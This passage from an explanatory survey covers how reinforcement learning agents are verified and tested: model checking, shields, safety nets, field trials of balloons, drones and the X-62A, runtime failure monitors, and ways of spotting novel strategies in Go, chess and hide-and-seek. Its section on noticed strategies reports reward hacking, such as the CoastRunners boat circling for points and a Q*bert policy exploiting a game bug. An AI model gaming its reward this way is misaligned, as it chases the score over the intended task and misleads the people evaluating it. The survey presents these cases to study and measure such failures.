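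This shortcut is valid only if history doesn't matter. Suppose the robot's first encounter usually means it has entered a crowd, so its chance of meeting someone again is 0.5 instead of 0.1. The probability of a collision is then $0.1 \times 0.02/(1 - 0.98 \times 0.5)$, or about 0.0039, nearly twice the original answer. Engineers can add a "crowd" state to the chain, but only if they know that crowds matter.

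### Model checking in practice

Dong, Zhao and Huang (2022), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, built a chain for a small wheeled robot that steers with a laser scanner. Its states are risk levels based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, ranging from negligible (more than three metres) through the next level (two to three metres) up to a crash. They estimated the probabilities from 300 sampled runs and used PRISM to compute several properties, including safety, which is the probability of finishing without a crash, and resilience, which measures how little the robot strays from a low-risk route on successful missions.

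Dong and colleagues found that training stabilised resilience but did not improve it, which they attribute to the reward not including resilience. As they added sensor noise, safety fell but measured resilience rose. They suggest that resilience rose partly because the worst runs ended in crashes, which the definition of resilience excludes. Their results changed little as the sample grew to 500 runs, but they calculated no confidence intervals. By the $3/n$ rule, even 300 runs without a crash would show only that the crash probability is below about 1%.

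The choice of property to verify can matter as much as the data. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a grid of 36 squares while a second agent learned to collide with it. They tested the agent with no defence and with each of three defences, and concluded that none of the four scenarios was safe, though their results varied. In three scenarios, the model checker calculated that the agent had no chance of ever reaching its goal. In the other, where the agent earned extra reward for approaching the goal, it was certain to arrive eventually but had only a 10% chance of doing so within 100 steps.

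All of these properties concern reaching the goal, although the researchers define safe behaviour as avoiding collisions. One defence made the agent reject its preferred move if that move would cause a collision. This agent's collision rate was close to zero by the end of training, but it failed every check because it never reached the goal. The chain couldn't represent collisions because its states were only the agent's own positions. The agent that was "certain" to arrive had a measured collision rate of 5%, and a collision ended the episode.

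Engineers can also use a model checker before training, to decide what an agent may do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) simulated two robots that had to visit every room of a nuclear plant three times. One room was radioactive, and each visit there added between 0.03 and 0.07 to a running total of damage risk, depending on the route. The researchers required a probability of at least 0.80 of completing the visits, a battery level of at least 0.35, and a total risk of at most 0.20. The model checker PRISM found a plan that met these limits in a simplified model, and the robots then learned within that plan.

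Over 200 training episodes, the restricted robots stayed within the battery and risk limits. Unrestricted robots took more than 150 episodes to complete the task consistently. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk, 0.09, but broke the battery limit. Riley and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to the simplified model. They allowed for some error by assuming the longest distance between rooms when calculating battery use, but a blocked corridor could still invalidate the plan.

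### Shielding

A shield checks each action just before the agent carries it out and blocks any action that the shield's model cannot show to be safe. A safe action must lead to a safe position from which the agent can keep choosing safe actions until the episode ends. If the shield checked only the next position, it might let the agent enter one where every option leads to a collision.

For example, suppose the hospital robot drives at 1 metre per second, chooses an action every half second and takes a second to stop. If it keeps its speed for one more step and then brakes, it travels 1 metre in 1.5 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres in that time. The shield must therefore make the robot brake immediately if anyone ahead is within 3.25 metres. For a person running at 3 metres per second, the distance rises to 5.5 metres. Using the longer distance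 would extend the safety guarantee to runners, but it might leave the robot stationary for much of the day.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compare three ways to keep an agent from taking unsafe actions. A shield can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, replace it with the closest safe one, or let the agent choose only from safe actions. They tested these methods on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each. Shielded agents never broke the safety limits, while unshielded agents still did after training had converged. On the quadrotor, the first method gave the highest average reward. Adding a small penalty for each intervention raised the reward further and led the agents to need the shield less often.

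The theory predicts these results because the simulated disturbances stayed within the limits assumed in the shield's design. On a real robot, the model must cover everything relevant that can happen, and the sensors must measure the surroundings to within known error limits. A shield can't protect a patient on the floor whom the robot's scanner misses. A shield also changes which situations the robot gets into, so testers have to test the policy and shield together.

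A simple shield can be a list of every sub-region in which a network breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues considered checking such a list before each movement of a robot arm. Each movement takes about 0.01 seconds. Searching the list took less time than that for networks with low violation rates, but it took 1.02 seconds at a violation rate of about 12%, which is far too long.

### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues use a similar list for aircraft networks, where the original table gives the correct action for every grid point. They run each network at every point and store the correct action wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the list, the system uses the stored action, and otherwise it uses the network. They call this combination a safety net.

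They built safety nets for two simplified, openly available systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical avoidance.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and list together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point by construction, no matter how poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this exhaustive check would meet several of EASA's objectives for learned components.

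The guarantee does not cover situations between grid points, where rounding could select a different action from the one the original system would choose by interpolation. An earlier safety net by other researchers covered continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach.

The memory saving is also doubtful for these simplified systems. A plain list of the correct actions, at one byte per grid point, would take only about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues instead compare the safety nets with the 4 GiB table needed for a fuller version of the system. They expect more efficient storage to shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB.

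This method would work for few reinforcement learning agents, because it needs a table of trusted answers for every situation. Nobody has such a table for a robot in a hospital corridor, and if they did, the robot could follow the table instead of a learned policy.

### Network size and missing properties

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Methods based on ranges are faster but can be extremely imprecise. In one test by Corsi and colleagues, the true scores covered a range 0.0091 wide, but a leading verifier calculated a width of 11 before splitting the region. Sampling 20 points gave a much closer estimate of 0.0063, but a range that is too narrow can't support a proof because it may leave out a failure. Over an episode, the imprecision of each step carries over to the next, so the calculated set of possible positions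 can grow until it includes a collision that could never happen.

Even a fast solver needs a mathematical description of the region. For a robot with range sensors, "a person within a metre" can translate into limits on a few distance readings. If the robot has a camera instead, the same condition covers every possible image of a nearby person, and nobody can write those images as limits on pixel values.

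A proof covers only the properties someone specified. Corsi and colleagues also tested an aircraft agent that satisfied all 15 standard ACAS properties, and its estimated collision rate was still 0.56%, little better than that of their best agent with two imperfectly satisfied rules. The proofs were correct, but satisfying all 15 properties does not rule out collisions.

### Why proofs rarely reveal new strategies

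A successful proof does not show how an agent satisfies the property. A robot that drives normally, one that reverses everywhere and one that never leaves its charger could all satisfy "the robot never hits anyone". An engineer could use a solver to check whether the robot ever reverses for a whole delivery, but only after thinking of that possibility.

A failed proof can be more informative, because some solvers return a counterexample. For a property of the network alone, the counterexample is a single input and the resulting action, which may expose a strange reaction but not a strategy. For a property of whole deliveries, it can be a complete trajectory. If engineers try to prove that the robot always stays out of the wards, for example, the solver might return a delivery in which the robot cuts through a ward to avoid the crowded lobby. The safety check would then have revealed a route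 that nobody planned.

Such discoveries depend on luck, because the new strategy has to break a rule that someone wrote for another reason. Even then, the solver may return a dull counterexample, since any violation counts. If the model leaves out the door between the lobby and the ward, the solver cannot find the shortcut.

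## Physical trials and operating records

Physical trials can show how an agent copes with conditions that a simulation's programmers left out. For a hospital robot, these can include freshly mopped floors, worn wheels, weak radio signals and children who have learned that the robot always stops for them. However, physical trials are slow and expensive, and testers can rarely repeat a situation exactly.

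*Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) describes these difficulties at Loon, an Alphabet company that supplied mobile internet from balloons. The steering software ran in data centres, and a satellite message to a balloon and back typically took one to three minutes, so responses to a sudden loss of altitude had to run on the balloon. Wear in the pump or the balloon's envelope could change which manoeuvres were possible. When a radio link failed, engineers could not simply send the balloon past the ground station again, because it might take three to five days to drift back and then pass on the other side of the station.

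### Balloons in the stratosphere

Loon's balloons could not propel themselves sideways. To stay near a place, they had to rise or sink into a wind blowing the right way, but they could measure the wind only at their own position and in their wake. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chose whether to ascend, descend or stay at the same altitude. During training, the policy received the full reward when the balloon was within 50 kilometres of a ground station, and the reward halved with every further 100 kilometres.

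Loon first flew a balloon steered by a learned controller over Peru in July 2019, near a second balloon steered by StationSeeker, a controller that engineers had designed by hand. Candido (2020) reports in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. Since one pair of balloons could differ by luck, Loon then ran a 39-day trial over the Pacific, in which a newer version, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours. According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, Perciatelli44 stayed in range 7% more often than StationSeeker and used 4 watts less power. Power mattered because the solar panels that powered the steering also ran the communications equipment.

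The engineers also compared the flight paths. StationSeeker headed straight for the target, often overshot it and had to turn back. Perciatelli44 approached the target less often and drifted within the permitted area, which explains much of the power saving.

AI Business quotes the scientific paper on the controller as giving a much larger lead than the one seen in flight, with the learned controller staying in range 55.1% of the time on average and StationSeeker 40.5%. These figures presumably come from simulation. Loon held the Pacific trial where StationSeeker was known to do very well, which left less room for improvement, so the smaller lead in flight does not prove that the simulator was wrong. To measure the simulator's error, engineers would have to simulate the same place in the same weeks as the trial.

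The trial's result also depended on which controller the learned one was compared with. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that needs no training and repeatedly plans a route from the wind forecast. In a public simulator of Loon's task, it spent up to 24% more time in range than Perciatelli44 but needed more computation during flight. The Pacific flights therefore showed that the learned controller outperformed Loon's hand-written rules, but not that learning was the best available method.

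The operating record reflects the whole system, including its safeguards, rather than the learned policy alone. The learned controller's network ran inside a safety layer, and flight engineers supervised the fleet day and night. In regular service, the software switched a balloon heading for a no-fly zone to a special controller. A balloon that lost contact held its last instructed altitude and began to descend after a set time, such as three hours.

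Even a perfect record over 3,000 hours would prove little about rare failures. By the $3/n$ rule, it would show only that the system loses a balloon less than once per 1,000 flight hours, or about 42 days, but Loon's balloons typically stayed up for hundreds of days. The true bound would be weaker still, because flights in the same winds are not independent.

### A racing drone

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced their drone Swift against three human champions, who steered similar drones by watching video from onboard cameras. Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time. Of its ten defeats, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from flying more slowly.

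Swift lost at least 8 of the 25 races (32%) through a collision, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 54%. Some of the collisions with opponents may have been the human pilot's fault, and a tester would have to check each recording to find out.

To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded how the drone's real movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They added models of these errors to the simulator and continued training there. The correction suited the conditions in which they collected the data, and they warn that a change in the track's appearance, such as different lighting, could still make the system fail.

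Races against human pilots revealed two weaknesses in Swift that timing it alone on an empty track would not have shown. Swift did not know whether it was ahead and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human pilot can slow down to avoid a crash when comfortably ahead and take more risks when behind. Swift also had no training in recovering from a crash, while human pilots often carried on if their drone still worked.

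Because nobody was aboard the drone, the researchers could let a dangerous manoeuvre end in a crash and record the result, which testers of a crewed aircraft cannot do.

### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Four teams tested different AI agents on it in the first flights of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2023) reports that a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. The flights revealed some differences from the simulated results but no major problems.

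In September 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew the two aircraft nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the programme had by then made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

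Breaking Defense (2024) cites DARPA's statement that the aircraft never violated the norms human pilots follow for safe flight. Officials did not treat victory as the main measure. Compliance with these norms is a useful measure of behaviour because a breach can reveal a dangerous habit long before a collision. But readers need the list of norms and the flight data to judge the result. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the Department of Defense had not answered its questions about the agents by publication.

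If all 21 flights had used the same software and none had broken a norm, the upper bound on the chance of a breach would be 13% per flight. But the software changed repeatedly, so each version flew far fewer times. The Air Force Research Laboratory notes that engineers could swap algorithms in minutes, which helped them respond quickly to what they learned in the tests.

### Failures that supervision hides

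When a safety pilot or supervisor takes over, no one can observe whether an accident would have happened otherwise. Suppose a supervisor stops the hospital robot in 20 of 1,000 deliveries and no collisions occur. Without the supervisor, the robot might have hit someone in any number of those 20 deliveries, so its collision rate in this trial could have been anything from zero to 2%. Reporting "no collisions" gives only the lower end of that range.

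Testers can narrow the range by restarting a simulation from the moment before each intervention and letting the policy continue, although the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Engineers used recordings in a related way during later X-62A flights, in which Lockheed Martin's software practised evading missiles. Bolt Flight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests Aboard U.S. Air Force* describes how they replayed each flight in simulation, compared the predicted and actual behaviour, and revised the software before flying again.

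Selection also happens before a trial begins, because developers usually fly only agents that have done well in simulation. They also reasonably start with easy conditions. If a trial ends before conditions become difficult, its failure rate will be lower than the rate in service. Short trials also miss slow changes, such as wear or people's growing familiarity with a robot. A visitor who keeps their distance in the first week may walk straight in front of the robot in the tenth.

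### Predicting failures during operation

Engineers can keep collecting evidence after a trial by monitoring the agent in service. A monitor estimates whether the current episode is heading for a failure and can trigger a backup, whereas a shield blocks single actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) describes a switch that transfers control from the learned agent to a backup when a monitor detects a problem.

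Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, developed a monitor that uses only an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the return from each available action. It works in four steps:

1. Run the agent from many starting points and label each episode safe or unsafe.
2. Merge states in which the agent's Q-values are similar. To do this, divide each Q-value by a chosen number $d$ and round up. States that give the same results for every action count as one abstract state, so a larger $d$ makes the grouping coarser. With $d = 0.1$, estimates of 0.55 and 0.58 both become 6.
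3. Describe each episode by a list of ones and zeros that records which abstract states the agent has visited.
4. Train a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees that vote, to estimate from this list the probability that the episode will become unsafe.

In a simulated highway task, the grouping reduced 115,730 states to 136. During operation, the monitor updates its estimate at every timestep and raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's 95% interval reaches 50%. The interval is based on how much the trees disagree and narrows as developers add more trees, so it does not capture all the uncertainty about a failure.

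Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 episodes of each of three simulated tasks. A violation was a cart leaving its permitted track, a car crossing the left edge of its valley, or a collision on the highway.

| | Cart Pole | Mountain Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 99 | 132 | 59 |
| Unsafe episodes predicted | 99 | 132 | 40 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| False alarms as a share of safe episodes | about 1% | 0.2% | about 5% |
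| Average timestep of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Average timesteps left before the violation | 105 | 74 | 3 |

The highway results are the most relevant to a robot working among people, but they are by far the weakest. The monitor missed 19 of the 59 collisions. Since only 59 episodes were unsafe, at least 44% of its alarms must have been false. Some alarms came just one timestep before the collision, and these would come too late for the hospital robot, which needs two timesteps to stop.

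Raising an alarm only when the lower end of the interval passed 50% cut false alarms on Cart Pole from 11 to none, but delayed the average alarm from timestep 41 to 57. On the highway, false alarms fell only from 46 to 38. Recording how often the agent visited each abstract state made predictions more accurate late in a highway episode, but increased false alarms to 67 under the original rule.

False alarms would matter more with a safer agent. At 200 deliveries a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would stop the hospital robot about ten times daily. If the robot were at its limit of one collision in 10,000 deliveries, staff would get about 500 false alarms for every collision and might well start to ignore the alarms.

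A safe agent also provides few examples of failure for training the monitor. The highway monitor learned from 4,000 episodes, of which 222 were unsafe. The hospital robot would need over two million deliveries to produce 222 collisions. A simulator could produce them faster, but the monitor would then learn nothing about whatever the simulator leaves out.

Like HIGHLIGHTS, the monitor relies on the agent's own estimates, so it may give no warning of a danger that those estimates miss. The researchers let every episode run to its end to check the predictions, so they did not test whether the warnings could prevent accidents. Sudden braking after an alarm could itself cause a collision.

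### What incident records can establish

Incident reports usually describe what a machine did and who or what it harmed. They seldom state whether the controller was trained with reinforcement learning, let alone which version was running or what reward its developers used. For instance, the short official accounts of the X-62A refer broadly to machine learning and AI, although four teams supplied different agents.

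Loon's fleet shows why operating records should include the cause of an incident. The fleet used learned controllers, hand-written rules and software that searched through possible routes. Other programs drew long-range maps and assigned balloons to destinations, and engineers could override the automation. If a balloon entered a no-fly zone, the cause might have been the learned policy, a bad wind forecast, a misleading map or a late transfer to the special controller. A record containing only the words "balloon entered no-fly zone" would not distinguish between these causes.

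Some failures have nothing to do with the policy. Of the hundreds of communications units Loon flew, it made two unusable, a risk it had accepted so that it could update their software often. The flight systems were unaffected, and the balloons landed safely. Anyone who counted every failure on a balloon steered by reinforcement learning could wrongly blame the training for failures like these.

Alexander and colleagues found it essential to store both the predicted and the actual state of the system, so that engineers could review the moments before a fault. For a learned controller, the log should also contain the observations, the action the policy selected and the action the machine carried out. Investigators can then run the same frozen policy on the same observations. If the policy again selects acceleration towards a person, they can rule out a worn brake as the sole cause. To show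 that a particular reward caused this behaviour, they would also have to train comparable policies with a different reward and test them in the same situation.

Records also need to include the number of uneventful episodes. If a single robot makes 200 deliveries a day, ten collisions in a year would be a rate of one in 7,300 deliveries, which is above the hospital's limit. Ten collisions among five such robots would be a rate of one in 36,500, which is well within the limit.

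## How novel strategies have been found and measured

An operating log may contain useful new strategies as well as faults, but it does not label them as new. In the best-known cases, people noticed a new strategy because someone who understood the task was watching the agent or because a score looked implausibly good.

### Strategies that somebody noticed

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when professionals usually play on the third and fourth lines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call the move exceptionally strong and report that it surprised both Lee and the commentators. Experts were following every move of the match,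 so they were very unlikely to miss this one, but nobody watched the vast number of practice games AlphaGo had played against itself.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes another case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it raced better than people.

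DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate the risks of reward shaping, which means adding small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. A designer can avoid this side effect by giving each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and adding the reward

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

at each step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

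$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so driving in circles earns nothing extra. Rewards for hitting targets do not cancel out over a lap.

In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of cubes. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning algorithms. This strategy creates 798 random variants of a network, runs each for one episode and averages the best 50. Under one of their three Q\*bert policies, the character completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. A bug kept the game from advancing to the second level, and the policy collected nearly a million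 points. The researchers did not know what triggered the bug.

The policy exploited the bug in only 8 of 30 evaluation episodes. Its mean score was 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the other two policies. Its standard deviation was 433,050, so the mean was not typical of episodes with the bug or of those without it. Such a large spread is a good reason to watch the recordings.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprises from experiments in which programs or simulated creatures evolve through copying, random change and selection. In one, researchers evolved a controller for the cable that stops a landing aircraft, and the results were suspiciously good. The controller had produced a force that would have broken up a real aircraft, but the number was too large for the computer to store, so the simulator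 recorded it as zero.

In another account, researchers used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, and sorted them into a grid by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They expected no gait to fill the cell for feet that never touched the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The strategy was easy to notice because the grid included a cell for behaviour that had seemed impossible.

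### Strategies that nobody noticed

Published cases include only the strategies that someone noticed, so they can't show how many have been missed. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 accounts from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits". They explain that researchers usually treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and pass the story on by word of mouth. The collection therefore doesn't show how often surprises occur, and it probably favours spectacular ones. An exploit that raises a score by 2% is less interesting to retell, and researchers may mistake it for ordinary progress.

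Even a spectacular strategy is easy to miss if it is rare. Someone who watched three episodes of the Q\*bert policy would have had a 39% chance of missing the bug, since $(22/30)^3 \approx 0.39$. An observer also has to recognise the strategy as new, and most people would have seen move 37 as an ordinary move.

Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *BRAXLINES*, note that researchers often judge behaviour learned without a task reward by eye, which is hard to automate. Trajectory clustering and novelty search can pick out unusual episodes for people to watch. However, these methods compare an agent's episodes only with one another, so they will miss a strategy that the agent uses all the time, even if no human has ever tried it.

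### Rarity under a model of human play

To compare an agent with people, researchers can train a network on human games to predict the next move. Let $p_H(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a human would choose action $a$ in state $s$ according to this model. The surprisal of the action is

$$I(s,a) = -\log_2 p_H(a \mid s),$$

measured in bits. A move that half of all players would choose has a surprisal of 1 bit. AlphaGo began its training by imitating human games, so it contained a model of this kind, which put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. That is 13.3 bits.

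Rarity alone is a poor measure, because people also rarely play terrible moves. A nearly empty Go board offers more than 300 legal moves, and at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more, so a program that played at random would look highly original. Lehman and colleagues adopt a common definition of creativity that requires a result to be effective as well as original. To measure effectiveness in a game, one could calculate

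$$\Delta(s,a) = W(s,a) - \sum_b p_H(b \mid s)\,W(s,b),$$

where $W(s,a)$ is the estimated chance of winning after action $a$. If a typical human choice leaves a 48% chance of winning and the program's move leaves 55%, then $\Delta$ is 7 percentage points. A move with high surprisal and a positive $\Delta$ deserves an expert's attention.

The estimate $W$ usually comes from a strong program, which may have blind spots, as KataGo did with encirclements. Surprisal can also miss a strategy that combines common moves in a new way. Multiplying the probabilities of all the moves in a sequence doesn't solve this, because every long sequence is rare. Sixty moves with a probability of 0.4 each have a joint probability of about $10^{-24}$, even if each is the most popular choice.

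### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from Go programs.

The Decision Quality Index measures the quality of a player's move by comparing it with the move KataGo chooses in the same position. KataGo estimates the chance of winning after each move, and the index is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the index is 97.

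To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that leaves known sequences at move 10 scores 50. This measure needs no model of human play, but it counts a familiar position as new if the players reached it by an unfamiliar order of moves. Shin and colleagues also found a similar pattern with a second measure of novelty.

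Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Novelty also jumped after these programs appeared. Before then, it had tended to fall as the database grew, because each recorded game leaves fewer new sequences to find.

The researchers then compared the first new move of each game with all other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Before the programs appeared, the new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than the others. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new moves by 1.11, leaving the new moves about 0.09 points behind. Professionals had become much better at leaving known sequences, but their new moves were still no better on average than their other moves. The comparison is imperfect because the other moves include those played after the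 first new move, which also belong to sequences that nobody had played before.

Players might simply have memorised what the programs play, so Shin and colleagues ran several checks:

- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had left known sequences, so players could not have memorised the best replies, but quality rose here too.
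- They examined replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices, and these had also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the programs appeared. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These checks make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't prove that AlphaGo caused the change. Every professional could learn from the programs, so there was no comparison group, and any other change in professional Go around 2016 would have the same effect on the data. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs led to more novelty and whether novelty then improved decisions. KataGo is also an imperfect measure of decision quality, because players who trained with such programs may have picked up their habits, including bad ones that KataGo would not penalise. The two indices show that play changed, but they don't identify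 any particular strategy that players learned.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues searched the network of AlphaZero for individual concepts that human players lack. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) had shown that its network still represents many human chess concepts.

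They represented a concept as a vector $v$, with one number for each unit in a layer of the network. If $z$ is the list of the units' outputs for a chess position, the product $v^{\top}z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. The method had five steps.

1. **Choose positions.** They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. The stronger version had probably learned something that mattered in these positions.
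2. **Compare plans.** They let AlphaZero search ahead from each position and recorded the line of play it preferred and several that it rated lower.
3. **Find a vector.** They looked for the simplest vector whose concept was at least as strong at every step $t$ of the preferred line as in the inferior one:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t .$$

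Here $z_t^{+}$ comes from the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ from the inferior one. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, makes most entries zero. A working version must also exclude the vector of all zeros, which satisfies these conditions trivially. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something.

4. **Test whether another network can learn the concept.** They collected positions that illustrated each concept and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program in less than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
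5. **Test for novelty.** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced the vector better than patterns from human games did.

For the last step, they ran human and AlphaZero games through the network and extracted the main directions in which its outputs varied, $u_i^{h}$ for human games and $u_i^{a}$ for AlphaZero's. The novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2 ,$$

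which is the error left after rebuilding $v$ from $k$ human directions, minus the error left with $k$ of AlphaZero's. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both tests.

The score measures novelty relative to what people have played, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely appears in games because opponents prevent it. The test is also somewhat biased towards AlphaZero's directions, because the vectors came from positions in its games. A positive score therefore justifies showing the concept to an expert but does not prove that it is new.

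In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found further signs of a gap between human concepts and those of strong programs. They studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that humans lack, or they may encode familiar ideas in a form the researchers' methods could not detect.

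### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each three or four concepts. The grandmasters first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

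| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because gains in whole puzzles that fit this breakdown would have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average would then still be more than two standard errors above zero, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

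All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no control group. They may have improved partly because the first puzzles taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. Their experiment with student networks had a suitable control, in which some networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. A similar control for people would show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

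In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. According to AlphaZero's analysis, White stands better if the black pawn has advanced and is lost if it hasn't. Players already knew each part of this plan, but the combination was new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterwards.

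### Hide-and-seek

Researchers can compare a Go or chess agent with centuries of human play, but an invented game has no such record, so they have to recognise new strategies in other ways. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team received a reward for using objects, but six strategies appeared in turn.

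| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking them in place | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into the fort with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
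| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later |

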